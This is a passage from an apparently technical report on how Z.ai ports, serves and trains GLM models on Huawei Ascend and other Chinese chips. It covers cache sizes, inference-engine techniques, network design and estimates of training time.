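Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, published a less polished account in a July 2026 field study. It covers one machine with 16 Ascend 910 devices, running version 0.13 of vLLM-Ascend. Both models in the study came from the DeepSeek-V4-Flash family rather than GLM, but that family also combines a mixture of experts with sparse attention and multi-token prediction.

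The first was a text model of about 300 gigabytes in W8A8. It graded 20 other language models' answers to questions about values and safety, with tens of thousands of prompts for each model. The second, a 540-gigabyte model in 16-bit numbers, could also process images.

Yu had to make twelve changes to the plugin's source code before both models worked. Some faults appeared only after the engine seemed to have started successfully. In one case, the software had not reserved memory for part of the image model's sparse attention, so the engine crashed when the first real request arrived. In another, the image model was split into two stages on different devices, and the software wrongly merged several streams of data at the boundary, so the model kept running but gave wrong answers.

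Several speed features caused trouble, including FlashComm and multi-token prediction, which the GLM-5 team also uses on Ascend:

- FlashComm did not work with the image model, because one part of the software split the data among devices and another part expected it whole.
- A fused kernel for sending tokens to their experts also failed with the image model.
- Multi-token prediction was unreliable enough that the safest settings left it off.
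- Graph capture for the text model came with a warning that it was experimental and could run out of memory or hang. Yu did without it for the image model.

Under sustained load, the chips also reported occasional errors in CANN's own kernels, such as an attempt to read an out-of-range memory address. Each error killed the process. The error messages were mostly numeric codes, and Yu could rarely find the cause from the logs. A separate program therefore checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. A restart could take several minutes because the engine had to compile operators and prepare the weights before answering requests.

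Speed was also a problem. Total throughput should rise with more users in a well-functioning engine, but the text model's throughput peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests. At six or more, dozens of requests were waiting, more requests failed, and total throughput fell.

Both models eventually worked. The image model scored 57.8% on MMMU, a test of questions about images, and 48.0% on the test's harder version. These scores matched or beat those of the same model running in its original software. Yu concludes that the hardware is capable and that most of the cost of using it is engineering labor.

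The study is the best outside evidence of what goes wrong when serving models on Ascend, but it covers only one machine, and Yu describes the speed measurements as coarse. Yu also did not run the same workload on Nvidia chips. The software was old by July. GLM-5 support began only with version 0.17 of vLLM-Ascend, and vLLM's guide now uses version 0.22. The guide's GLM-5 examples use FlashComm, graph capture and three drafted tokens, so developers have probably fixed some of these faults, at least for text.

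Z.ai served 10 trillion tokens a day in August, which would also be hard to do with a limit of four streams per machine. Either the limit was specific to Yu's setup, or Z.ai had much better software or different chips. A company with a large engineering team can fix problems that would stop a small team, and it can spread the cost of the fixes over thousands of machines.

### The cost of supporting seven platforms

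The GLM-5 team says it has optimized the model for seven Chinese platforms, including Ascend. The other chipmakers have their own software, so engineers have to repeat much of the work. Hygon, for example, adapted GLM-5 with its own stack, DTK, and announced support on the day the model was released, according to gmt8press' *Hai Guang Information's DCU completes the first launch synchronous adaptation* (2026).

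Three fused kernels on seven platforms already make 21 kernels. Engineers may also need different versions for prefill and decode, for each number format and for each new generation of chips. They then have to work on the communication library, change the inference engine and test for silent errors of the kind Yu found. When any of these layers is updated, they may have to repeat some of the tests.

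Each new model design requires more porting work. In GLM-5.2, four layers share an indexer, and GLM-5.3-Flash uses a new type of attention that GLM-5's kernels don't cover. Z.ai reduced the labor for GLM-5.3-Flash by having an agent based on GLM-5.3 find bottlenecks and write some of the code, according to 爱范儿's *刚刚，智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* (2026).

Z.ai does only part of the porting itself. Hygon's engineers worked on the GLM-5 port, and chipmakers have a strong interest in running a popular model on the day it's released. FlagOS has also adapted GLM-5.2 to chips from Moore Threads, MetaX, Hygon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head. T-Head isn't among Z.ai's seven platforms.

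The extra work gives Z.ai more choice of suppliers, which is valuable when no Chinese chipmaker can meet the demand alone. But "support" can mean anything from producing correct answers to running fast enough to sell. The technical report has details only for Ascend, and Z.ai doesn't appear to have published comparable results for the other six.

### XCore Sigma

In July 2026, Z.ai bought a majority stake in XCore Sigma (中科加禾), a company that works on this problem. XCore Sigma came out of the compiler laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology. It was founded in 2023, according to 证券时报's *智谱收购AI异构算力软件供应商中科加禾60%股权*. By July 22, company records showed that 15 shareholders had left and that a Z.ai affiliate held about 60%. It is unclear who owns the rest. The headline of ITBear's *智谱数亿元收购中科加禾，补强AI Infra与国产算力适配能力* (2026) puts the price at several hundred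 million yuan.

XCore Sigma develops a compiler, a runtime and an inference engine. The compiler translates a general description of an operation into a kernel for a particular chip. Ideally, Z.ai could describe its indexer once and have the compiler produce seven versions, with the steps fused and the data movement planned for each chip. The runtime allocates memory and schedules the kernels while the model is in use. An inference engine built on both could then run the same model on chips from several makers.

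People familiar with the deal expect this to make better use of mixed chips, reduce the cost of inference and speed up deployment, according to the STAR Market Daily report relayed by 钛媒体. They described the purchase as complementing the gigawatt data center, which supplies the raw computing power. Such software would be especially useful there if the site holds chips from more than one maker.

Compilers can save a lot of work on the hundreds of ordinary operations in a model, but engineers often still write the few most important kernels by hand. For instance, fusing 13 operators so that an Ascend chip's cube and vector units work in parallel takes detailed knowledge of that chip. Compilers also can't fix faults in a chipmaker's drivers and libraries, which caused some of Yu's worst problems.

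Z.ai does not appear to have published any results from XCore Sigma's software on a GLM model. GLM-5.3-Flash was running on Chinese chips within about a month of the purchase, which left little time to build a new compiler into the system. 爱范儿 credits Z.ai's engineers and the GLM-5.3 agent with that work and doesn't mention XCore Sigma.

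## How does Z.ai serve a million-token model on chips short of memory?

Z.ai changed both the model and the software that runs it. GLM-5.3-Flash stores about an eighth as much data per token of context as GLM-5.3, and Z.ai built a dedicated inference engine on top of SGLang to spread that data over many chips. The company's launch text, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, names the engine's techniques but explains few of them. Other public sources describe most of them, though usually with tests on Nvidia chips.

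### How fast the cache grows

The KV cache grows by the same amount with every token. GLM-5.3's main cache, like GLM-5.2's, takes up about 90 kilobytes per token. The indexer needs a small cache of its own. A copy of GLM-5's configuration on Hugging Face gives its vectors 128 numbers each, and only one layer in four has an indexer, according to vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Optimizations, Part 1* (2026). At two bytes a number, the index vectors add

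20 × 128 × 2 bytes ≈ 5 KB

per token, for a total of 95 kilobytes. A coding agent that opens a 10,000-token file therefore adds almost a gigabyte to its cache, and a full context of 1,048,576 tokens takes up about 100 gigabytes.

On an eight-chip Ascend 910C machine, for example, an engine can use about 95% of the 1,024 gigabytes of memory. GLM-5.3's 8-bit weights leave about 220 gigabytes of that for all users' caches, which is enough for two full-length contexts only if the engine stores nothing twice. In the simplest setup, each of the machine's 16 devices keeps its own copy of the cache, and the memory is full at about 145,000 tokens.

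Nvidia chips have the same problem with this model. The vLLM team could not run GLM-5.3 at its full context length on a machine with eight H200s until it moved most of the cache to the machine's ordinary memory. Its method, Hybrid HiSparse, works because sparse attention reads only the tokens that the indexer selects. The index vectors stay on the chip, and the engine fetches other data when the model needs it. So far the method works only on Nvidia GPUs.

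### A model with a smaller cache

Z.ai reduced the cache mainly by replacing most of the attention layers with linear ones. According to Raschka's notes on the architecture, 34 of the 45 layers in GLM-5.3-Flash use linear attention and the other 11 use sparse attention. A linear layer keeps a table of numbers, called the state, and updates it with each new token instead of storing every token, so the state is the same size after ten tokens or a million. But the state is a lossy summary, so the model can't reliably use it to recover an exact variable name it read 500,000 tokens ago. Z.ai therefore uses the linear layers for nearby text and the sparse layers to look up details from the whole context.

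According to SGLang's deployment guide, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, the sparse layers also store fewer values per token, 512, down from 576, because they no longer keep separate position information.

Z.ai then shrank the index with IndexPool, which merges the vectors of every four tokens into one weighted average. The indexer compares each new token with the entire index, so it must read all of it each time. If the vectors are as large as GLM-5's and every sparse layer has an indexer, an unpooled index for a million tokens takes up about 3 gigabytes. A 910C would need about a millisecond to read it for every token it generates, separately for each user. Pooling cuts that to a quarter of a millisecond. Attention reads far less than the indexer, about 23 megabytes if it covers 2,048 selected tokens, as in GLM-5.

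Pooling reduces precision, since one relevant token may be obscured when it is averaged with three irrelevant ones. Z.ai does not appear to have published a test of the model with and without IndexPool.

With both changes, one token adds

- **main cache:** 11 × 512 × 2 bytes ≈ 11.3 KB
- **index vectors:** 11 × 128 ÷ 4 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.7 KB

or 12 kilobytes in all. The next table compares the two models on the eight-chip machine, with 8-bit weights and a 16-bit cache. The weight size for GLM-5.3-Flash comes from vLLM's recipe, *GLM-5.3-Flash*.

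| | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 753 GB | 329 GB |
| Time for a 910C to read the active weights | 13 ms | 6 ms |
| Cache per token | 95 KB | 12 KB |
| Cache for 100,000 tokens | 9.5 GB | 1.2 GB |
| Cache for a full context | 100 GB | 12.5 GB |
| Full contexts that fit, with nothing stored twice | 2 | 51 |

Z.ai reports smaller reductions than the table implies: 3.01 times for attention computation and 4.44 times for the cache. Its cache figure is an average per layer, and GLM-5.3-Flash also has fewer layers. For the whole model, the reduction is

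4.44 × 78 ÷ 45 ≈ 7.7 times,

close to the 7.9 in the table. The figure for computation applies to one attention head in one layer, so the reduction for the whole model also depends on the number of heads. Z.ai acknowledges that its cache per layer is still slightly larger than those of two rival models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The last row of the table is too optimistic because it leaves out the states of the linear layers. Memory figures in SGLang's guide for two setups on four Nvidia B300 chips imply that, on each chip, one state takes up as much memory as about 7,700 tokens of 8-bit cache. A state is small compared with the cache for an agent with 400,000 tokens of context, but larger than the cache for a short chat. The engine has to divide its memory between states and cache in advance. In one test with long agent sessions, total throughput rose by 26.3% when SGLang's developers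 gave less memory to states and more to the cache, and also changed how the engine schedules prefill.

### Changes to the engine

Memory is the main limit on Z.ai's Chinese chips, so the company looked for ways to use other resources instead. In the English launch text, Z.ai describes trading computation for bandwidth and communication for bandwidth. In the Chinese version, which DoNews carried in its report on *GLM-5.3-Flash*, the second trade is communication for memory, which fits the techniques better.

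Z.ai uses **W8A8 quantization**, with 8 bits for both weights and activations. The 8-bit weights take about 300 gigabytes less memory per copy of the model than 16-bit weights.

Z.ai stores the cache in a mix of INT8, FP8 and the 16-bit format BF16, but doesn't say which parts use which format. It would make sense to use BF16 where rounding does the most damage. The linear states are an obvious candidate, since the model updates them repeatedly and rounding errors can build up.

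On Nvidia's GB300, SGLang's developers fitted about 1.8 times as many tokens into the same memory by storing the cache in FP8 instead of BF16. Scores on a test of school mathematics did not measurably drop, but the test uses short problems, so it is weak evidence about contexts of a million tokens.

The use of FP8 is also a small clue about the hardware, because the 910C doesn't support it natively. Z.ai may have newer chips or chips from several makers, or it may use FP8 only for storage.

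**Tensor parallelism within a machine.** Tensor parallelism splits one layer's matrices across several chips, which then combine their partial results. Z.ai uses it for two parts of the model. In linear attention, each head has its own state, so the engine can give each chip a few heads and store each state only once. The sparse layers are harder to split this way because all their heads share the same compressed cache.

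Z.ai also splits the LM head across chips. This is the last matrix in the network, and it turns the model's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In GLM-5, it has about 155,000 × 6,144 ≈ 950 million numbers, which take up 1.9 gigabytes in 16-bit form, or about 0.24 gigabytes per chip when eight chips share it. The chips have to exchange results at every step, so Z.ai keeps each group inside one machine, where the links are fastest.

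With **Layer Split**, each chip stores the shared cache for only some of the sparse layers. Shortly before the model reaches a layer, the chip that holds that layer's cache broadcasts it to the others, which discard it after use. The main broadcast happens while the chips are busy with the indexer, which hides most of the delay. Z.ai developed the method for earlier GLM-5 models, according to OpenClaw Eco's *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a summary of one of Z.ai's engineering posts.

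On a machine with eight chips, Layer Split has each chip store the cache for only one or two of GLM-5.3-Flash's 11 sparse layers. For a full context, that takes at most 2.3 gigabytes per chip instead of 12.5. In a test with GLM-5.1 where 90% of the input was already cached, throughput rose by 10% to 132% for requests of 40,000 to 120,000 tokens, and longer requests gained the most. Layer Split suits prefill best because thousands of new tokens can share one broadcast, while in decode the chips would have to repeat the broadcast for every few tokens.

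**ReplaySSM.** The remaining technique saves bandwidth in the linear layers. *ReplaySSM*, a post on Tri Dao's blog, explains it with a simpler relative of GLM's linear attention. For each new token t, the layer updates its state S and computes an output y:

Sₜ = aₜSₜ₋₁ + Δₜvₜkₜᵀ, yₜ = Sₜqₜ

Here v, k and q are short vectors the layer calculates from the token, a is a number that makes older information fade, and Δ sets the weight of the new information. The update takes little arithmetic, but an ordinary engine reads the whole state from memory and writes it back for every token.

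ReplaySSM leaves the old state S₀ in memory and saves only the short vectors for the most recent tokens. It gets the same output from

yₜ = āS₀qₜ + Σⱼ sⱼvⱼ(kⱼᵀqₜ),

where ā and sⱼ are the accumulated fading factors. The part in parentheses is a single number, so the chip never has to build the updated state. For a head with a 128 × 128 state in 32-bit numbers, the ordinary method moves about 132 kilobytes per token. With 16 recent tokens saved, ReplaySSM moves about 75, or 43% less. When the list of saved tokens is full, the engine folds them into the state and starts again.

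ReplaySSM is especially useful for models that draft several tokens ahead, as the GLM models do. If the model rejects a draft, an ordinary engine has to restore an earlier copy of the state, so it must save one copy per drafted token. ReplaySSM instead deletes the rejected tokens from its list. In tests on Nvidia B300 chips with other models, decoding was up to 1.43 times as fast without drafting and 1.87 to 1.96 times as fast with it. Z.ai had to write its own version for Chinese chips and has not published how much it gained.

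### One request through three pools

Z.ai divides its chips into separate pools for image encoding, prefill and decode, an arrangement it calls Encode–Prefill–Decode. Suppose a coding agent has built up a context of 400,000 tokens. It tests a web page and sends the model the results, a 2,000-token log and a screenshot.

1. **Encode.** A chip in the first pool runs the model's vision encoder, which turns the screenshot into a series of vectors that the language model can process like tokens.
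2. **Prefill.** A group of chips in the second pool finds the cache from the agent's previous turn and processes only the new tokens. For the log, this takes 2 × 18 billion × 2,000 = 72 trillion operations, or about 45 milliseconds on one 910C at its peak. Processing the entire context again would take 9 seconds, without counting attention.
3. **Transfer.** The prefill chips send the cache and the linear states over the network to the decode pool. In 8-bit form, the cache for the whole context is about 2.4 gigabytes.
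4. **Decode.** The decode chips generate the answer token by token. At each step they read the active weights, the states, the index and the selected parts of the cache. The answer may be another command, and then the agent runs it and the process begins again.

Without separate pools of chips for prefill and decode, one user's long prompt could delay other users' answers. Images and video cause similar delays. When SGLang's developers moved the vision encoder to its own process on a machine with four GB300s, the longest pause in text generation during a test with long videos fell from 5.53 to 1.79 seconds. Separate pools also let Z.ai add decode chips without buying more for prefill, or use different chips for each.

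Other systems already separate prefill from decode. *ARK* (2026), a paper on network routing, lists Moonshot's Kimi chatbot and Nvidia's Dynamo software among them. This is harder with GLM-5.3-Flash because the engine has to track two kinds of memory. It can shorten a normal cache by ignoring the last entries, but it can't do the same with a linear state, which overwrites itself, as LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) explains for a similar model. To reuse the agent's 400,000 tokens, the engine must have saved a copy of every linear state at a suitable point.

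Public software only partly matches Z.ai's system. SGLang's guide describes the separation of prefill and decode for this model as a preview. Its developers have tested it only with dummy weights, and drafting tokens ahead doesn't yet work with it. vLLM's recipe includes a working setup with 32 Ascend 910B chips, eight in each of four machines, with two machines for prefill and two for decode. Z.ai says its own system works across tens of thousands of chips.

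Separate pools can also introduce errors. Z.ai's users complained that GLM-5 sometimes produced garbled or repetitive text in coding tasks, according to OpenClaw Eco. The team could reproduce this only under heavy load. When the system cancelled a request, the decode side sometimes reused that request's memory for another one while prefill chips were still writing the old cache into it. The model then continued the second user's request from a mixture of two contexts.

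Z.ai changed the engine so that decode frees the memory only after prefill confirms that no data is on the way, which cut the error rate by more than two-thirds. Few users would have noticed such a rare fault, and checking for correct answers on a lightly loaded machine isn't enough to catch faults like it.

### The threefold gain

Z.ai says the finished engine has three times the "end-to-end serving performance" of its first version on the same hardware. It doesn't define the first version or the measure, which could be total tokens per second, tokens per second at a fixed response time, or something else. Request length also matters a great deal, as the Layer Split results show.

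A threefold gain is plausible without any unusual breakthrough. If the first version used 16-bit numbers, W8A8 alone could have nearly doubled its speed, and ReplaySSM's best result without drafting would bring the total to

2 × 1.43 ≈ 2.9 times.

In practice, gains rarely multiply this neatly, but Z.ai also used several other techniques. A threefold gain would be modest if the first version was a quick port of SGLang with many slow operations. The threefold figure measures how much the engineers improved their own software, not how close that software comes to the chips' limits. It is also separate from Z.ai's claim that its costs match those of Nvidia GPUs.

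A GLM-5.3 agent contributed to the threefold gain by helping Z.ai's engineers write kernels and find bottlenecks. Writing kernels is a good task for an agent because a program can check each version's results and speed. GLM-5.3 improved the system that serves a different model, GLM-5.3-Flash, although Z.ai describes this as a loop in which the model improved its own serving system. The company has not said how many kernels the agent wrote or how much of the gain came from them.

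### Why separate pools load the network

A system that runs prefill and decode on the same chips can leave the cache where it is. A system with separate pools has to send each request's cache across the network, and the user waits for the first token until the cache arrives. For Meta's older Llama-3-70B, the cache for a prompt of only 4,000 tokens is 1.3 gigabytes, according to *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026). That is more than 25 times as much per token as GLM-5.3-Flash needs in the same 16-bit format.

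Coding agents make the problem worse. In the example above, the prefill chips process 2,000 new tokens but may have to send the cache for all 402,000. A network link of 400 gigabits a second carries 50 gigabytes a second, so the transfer takes about 50 milliseconds, slightly longer than processing the new tokens. With GLM-5.3 and a 16-bit cache, the transfer would take about three-quarters of a second.

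The engine could avoid most of the transfer by sending each turn to the decode chips that handled the previous one. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) reports that operators usually choose the least busy chips instead, so the whole cache often has to move. In its analysis of a week of traffic from one application at Alibaba, the transfer typically took 1.1 times as long as prefill.

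The network between machines often makes these delays longer. In the usual design, each chip connects to a "leaf" switch, and the leaf switches connect to one another through a layer of "spine" switches. For each transfer, the network picks a spine switch by a fixed formula that ignores how busy the links are. Thousands of small transfers spread roughly evenly across the links, but a few huge ones may end up on the same link while others are idle. Prefill machines also tend to be next to each other and share leaf switches, so the same links are constantly overloaded.

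### ZCube

The ZCube network design avoids this by removing the spine layer. It has two groups of switches and connects each chip to one switch in each group. In an example with 32 chips and four switches per group, the first switch in one group serves chips 1 to 8, while the first switch in the other serves chips 1, 5, 9 and so on up to 29. Every switch in one group links directly to every switch in the other, and exactly one route connects any two chips.

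If chips 1 to 8 all do prefill, their outgoing traffic enters the network through four switches, two chips per switch, so it spreads evenly. In a simulation with 128 chips, a quarter of them doing prefill, the busiest link carried 4.5 times the average load in the usual design and 1.33 times in ZCube.

The results from real GLM traffic come from Chen (2026), in *Fewer Paths, Better Performance*. Chen works for Harnets.AI, the company that rebuilt the network of a cluster with a thousand GPUs serving GLM-5.1 for coding. After the change:

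- The network's switches and optical parts cost 33% less.
- Average throughput rose by 15%.
- The 99th-percentile time to first token, which only the slowest 1% of requests exceed, fell by 40.6%.

The comparison is fairly good because the GPUs, software and model settings stayed the same. The slowest requests also improved more than the average, as one would expect if a few overloaded links were the problem. But Chen gives only percentages, not absolute speeds, and doesn't report how user traffic changed between the two periods. The baseline network also ignores congestion, whereas some newer networks route data around busy links. ZCube is also slower to recover when a link fails, because a central controller has to find a detour, which takes milliseconds instead of microseconds.

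Chen calls the cluster's accelerators GPUs throughout but names neither their manufacturer nor the cluster's owner, which was presumably Z.ai or one of its suppliers. Huawei usually calls its Ascend chips NPUs, so the word "GPU" is weak evidence against Ascend, but Z.ai's researchers have also used it for Chinese chips. The paper appeared in July 2026, before Z.ai first tried to serve large-scale traffic from a big Chinese cluster. Nvidia hardware is therefore a reasonable guess, and the results are not evidence of how well Chinese chips perform.

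Z.ai has not said whether its Chinese cluster uses ZCube. The Chinese launch text mentions a "self-developed" high-bandwidth network, which could be ZCube, another Z.ai design or a chipmaker's technology. ZCube would probably help GLM-5.3-Flash less than it helped GLM-5.1, because the newer model has much less cache to move.

### Comparison with Huawei's CloudMatrix384

Huawei has published a more detailed account of serving a large model on Chinese chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo et al., 2025) describes a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips, connected by a very fast network so that they work almost as one large machine. Zuo and colleagues used it to serve DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active.

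The system also has separate pools for prefill and decode, but it splits the traffic between the chips' two networks. The faster network carries the constant exchange between experts, and the other carries the caches from prefill to decode, so a large cache can't delay that exchange. Z.ai's launch text doesn't mention splitting traffic this way.

Unlike Z.ai, Zuo and colleagues give speeds for each chip. In prefill, a 910C processed up to 6,688 tokens per second. In decode, it generated 1,943 tokens per second when each user could wait up to 50 milliseconds for the next token, and 538 when the limit was 15 milliseconds. The number of users a chip can serve at once follows from these figures:

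- **50 ms per token:** 1,943 × 0.050 ≈ 97 users
- **15 ms per token:** 538 × 0.015 ≈ 8 users

The tests used contexts of about 4,000 tokens, too short to cause the memory shortage that shaped Z.ai's engine. DeepSeek-R1's cache takes up about 70 kilobytes per token in 16-bit form. With 4,000 tokens each, 96 users need about 27 gigabytes, which a 910C can hold. With 100,000 tokens each, as in a typical large coding task, they would need about 670 gigabytes, more than five times the chip's memory. At that length, 96 users of GLM-5.3-Flash would need about 58 gigabytes with an 8-bit cache, plus some memory for the linear states.

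## What does training a GLM model on 10,000 Chinese chips require, and how well does it work?

The available evidence suggests that 10,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips could pre-train a model like GLM-5, though the run would probably take two to three months rather than the one month that a simple estimate gives. Z.ai does not appear to have published utilization or failure figures for training on any of its Chinese-chip clusters, including the gigawatt site. The best evidence is therefore Z.ai's description of its training software and the results other organizations have reported for similar models on Ascend chips.

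Huawei's Pangu Team describes two large training runs in *Pangu Ultra* (2025) and *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). In November 2026, state-owned China Telecom published *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), about its Xing 4 models, and the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute published *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), about post-training a DeepSeek model. None of these runs involved a GLM model, but the larger Xing 4 model has much the same attention design and optimizer as GLM-5.

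### The training software

The technical report *GLM-5* doesn't name the framework Z.ai used for pre-training. The methods it describes are common in Megatron, the Nvidia library that slime uses for training. The Pangu Team used Megatron with MindSpeed, Huawei's library for running Megatron on Ascend. China Telecom used MindSpore, Huawei's own framework, with the HyperParallel extension.

| Part of GLM-5's software | Purpose | Published counterpart on Ascend |
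|---|---|---|
| Interleaved pipeline parallelism | Spreads the layers over many chips with little idle time | MindSpeed and Megatron, in *Pangu Ultra* |
| Gradient sharding | Avoids storing the same corrections many times | HyperParallel, in *TeleChat to Xing4* |
| Distributed Muon optimizer | Works out how to change each weight matrix | HyperParallel, in *TeleChat to Xing4* |
| Activation offloading | Moves intermediate results to ordinary memory | Tensor swapping, in *Pangu Ultra MoE* |
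| slime | Runs reinforcement learning | slime, in *TeleChat to Xing4*; vLLM-Ascend and MindSpeed, in *SLAI T-Rex-V2* |

China Telecom used slime for a family of models built around Ascend, which suggests that slime works on Ascend chips, but its report doesn't specify which chips ran the reinforcement learning.

**Pipeline parallelism.** Each group of chips holds some of the model's layers, called a stage. The software divides a batch of text into micro-batches, which pass through the stages one after another like cars on an assembly line. The later stages have nothing to do at the start, and the earlier ones have nothing to do at the end. With p stages and m micro-batches, the idle share of the time, known as the pipeline bubble, is

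(p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + m).

The Pangu Ultra run had 8 stages and 128 copies of the model. With 2,048 sequences in a batch, each copy got 16, so the bubble would have been 7 ÷ 23, or about 30%. In an interleaved pipeline, each chip holds several smaller groups of layers from different parts of the network, so it can pass on its first results sooner. With six groups per chip, the bubble shrank to

7 ÷ (7 + 6 × 16) ≈ 6.8%.

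This gets harder as the cluster grows, because engineers can't enlarge the batch indefinitely. With twice as many copies of the model, each would get only 8 sequences, and the bubble would nearly double to 13%. GLM-5's software also uses an interleaved pipeline, and the team fills the remaining gaps by postponing some gradient calculations that no other chip depends on.

China Telecom removed the pipeline. Each chip keeps only a slice of a layer's weights, collects the rest from other chips just before using the layer, and then discards what it collected. Most of this traffic stays inside a SuperPoD, a group of Ascend chips with a very fast internal network. In a test on 1,024 chips with sequences of 262,144 tokens, the change shortened each training step from 36.4 to 31.8 seconds. It would probably help less on older Ascend clusters because their links are slower.

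**Saving memory.** Gradients are the corrections that training calculates for the model's weights. If 16 copies of a model train side by side, gradient sharding lets each copy store one-sixteenth of the combined gradients. The GLM-5 team also keeps full-size gradient buffers for only two stages at a time. Activations are intermediate results that the software computes on the way forward through the network and needs again on the way back. Activation offloading copies them to the server's ordinary memory and fetches them just in time.

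GLM-5's software saves memory at the last layer, which produces about 155,000 scores per token, by processing the sequence in chunks. At four bytes a score, the scores for a sequence of 202,752 tokens, the longest in GLM-5's training, would take up 126 gigabytes on a single chip, about the entire memory of a 910C. The scores for a chunk of 4,096 tokens would take up only 2.5 gigabytes.

In principle, none of these methods requires Nvidia hardware. But they save time only if the chips can move data while they calculate, so engineers have to adjust the timing for the Ascend chips and their communication library, HCCL.

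Muon is an optimizer, a rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Many optimizers adjust each weight separately, but Muon treats a whole matrix at once and evens out the strength of the change across different directions. This takes repeated multiplications of the full matrix, but each chip holds only a slice of it. In a simple version, every chip collects all the slices and does the same calculation.

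The GLM-5 team limits each chip to collecting the parameters it is responsible for. China Telecom assigns each matrix to one chip, which does the calculation and sends the results to the others. This reduced the step time further, from 31.8 to 28.9 seconds. Muon's extra work is mostly matrix multiplication, which suits Ascend chips.

GLM-5's shape suits Ascend chips less well. The chips are strong at matrix multiplication but weaker in memory bandwidth and in the small operations between multiplications, so models with fewer, wider layers run better on them. China Telecom gained about 10% in training throughput by giving its 285-billion-parameter model 45 layers with large experts instead of 60 layers with smaller ones. In Huawei's simulations of about 10,000 designs, the best had 61 layers and a width of 7,680. GLM-5.2 has 78 layers and a width of 6,144. GLM-5.3-Flash has 45 layers, which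 is closer to what suits Ascend, though Z.ai may have chosen that number to save cache memory.

### A simple estimate of the training time

The usual measure of training efficiency is model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of a cluster's peak arithmetic that goes into useful model computation:

MFU = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ peak operations per second.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the rule of six operations per parameter and token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition on the way forward, and the way back takes about twice as much work. By that rule, GLM-5's training took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If 10,000 chips each have a peak of 0.8 PFLOP/s, Alderson's estimate for the 910C, and reach an MFU of 30%, the training takes

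6.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 0.8 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3) ≈ 2.85 million seconds,

or 33 days. The next table varies the MFU and the share of time lost to failures, restarts and repeated work.

| MFU | No time lost | 10% lost | 25% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 66 days | 73 days | 88 days |
| 20% | 49 days | 55 days | 66 days |
| 30% | 33 days | 37 days | 44 days |
| 40% | 25 days | 27 days | 33 days |

The peak figure is also uncertain. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a paper on the sharding method that China Telecom used, calculates MFU from a peak of about 0.353 PFLOP/s per chip. The tests ran on an Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, which contains 910C chips, so "chip" there probably means one of the two halves of a 910C. A whole 910C would then reach about 0.71 PFLOP/s, and the 33-day estimate would rise to 37 days. If a company counts each half as a chip, a cluster of "10,000 chips" would need 75 days.

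### Measured runs on thousands of Ascend chips

| Model | Parameters | Chips | Reported MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra (April 2025) | 135 billion, all active | 8,192 Ascend | 52% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (May 2025) | 718 billion, 39 billion active | About 6,000 Ascend | 30.0% |
| Xing 4 (November 2026) | 285 billion, 17 billion active | 8,192 Ascend 910C | – |

Pangu Ultra is a dense model, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. By April 2025, Huawei had trained it on Ascend chips with 13.2 trillion tokens. This took about 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations, over 50% more than pre-training GLM-5. The Pangu Team reports no loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in prediction error that can damage a model during training.

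A dense model is easier to train efficiently, because its matrices are larger and its tokens don't have to travel between experts. Pangu Ultra MoE is a much better guide to GLM-5, since it has nearly the same total size and number of active parameters. The team began with an MFU of 18.9% on about 4,000 chips and raised it to 30.0% on about 6,000. The gains came from several sources:

- Recomputing some intermediate results, and moving others to ordinary memory, raised MFU by 15.8% over the baseline.
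- Overlapping communication with calculation brought the total gain to 28.6%.
- Reducing delays caused by the servers' ordinary processors brought it to 49.2%.
- Fusing small kernels brought it to 58.7%.

Ordinary processors prepare the data and send the accelerators their instructions. If one server is late, thousands of chips may have to wait for it. If each server had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a delay in any training step, a cluster of 64 servers would have a delay in 6% of its steps, and one of 1,024 servers in 64%. China Telecom's results fit this pattern. When it reserved processor cores for training and moved background tasks elsewhere, throughput rose by 1–2% on 512 accelerators and by 5–10% on 8,192.

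#### Checking the 33 days against a real run

*Pangu Ultra MoE* also gives an absolute speed, 1.46 million tokens per second. At that rate, GLM-5's 28.5 trillion tokens would take 226 days. The team designed the model for the Ascend 910B, so the cluster probably used that chip. On 10,000 of them, allowing for GLM-5's slightly higher number of active parameters, the time would be

226 × (6,000 ÷ 10,000) × (40 ÷ 39) ≈ 139 days.

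If a 910C is twice as fast as a 910B, training would take about 70 days, more than double the simple estimate. Both estimates assume a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 30%.

The reason for the gap is unclear. By the six-operations rule, each chip did about 57 trillion useful operations a second. That would be 30% of a peak of 190 trillion, which is about half the 400 trillion (0.4 PFLOP/s) assumed earlier for the 910B. Huawei may have used a lower peak or counted work that the rule leaves out, such as attention.

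MFU figures for mixture-of-experts models can also be wrong. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) found that Megatron's counter had overstated one such model's operations by a factor of about three. The corrected MFU was 18.45%. There is no evidence that Huawei's figures contain this error, but tokens per second are a safer basis for comparison.

The 70-day estimate could be too high, because Huawei has improved its software since then. Huawei's *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports a further 35% relative gain in MFU for a smaller model. A gain of that size would cut the 70 days to about 52. A SuperPoD's faster network could also shorten training, though GLM-5's many narrow layers would slow it down.

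#### Xing 4

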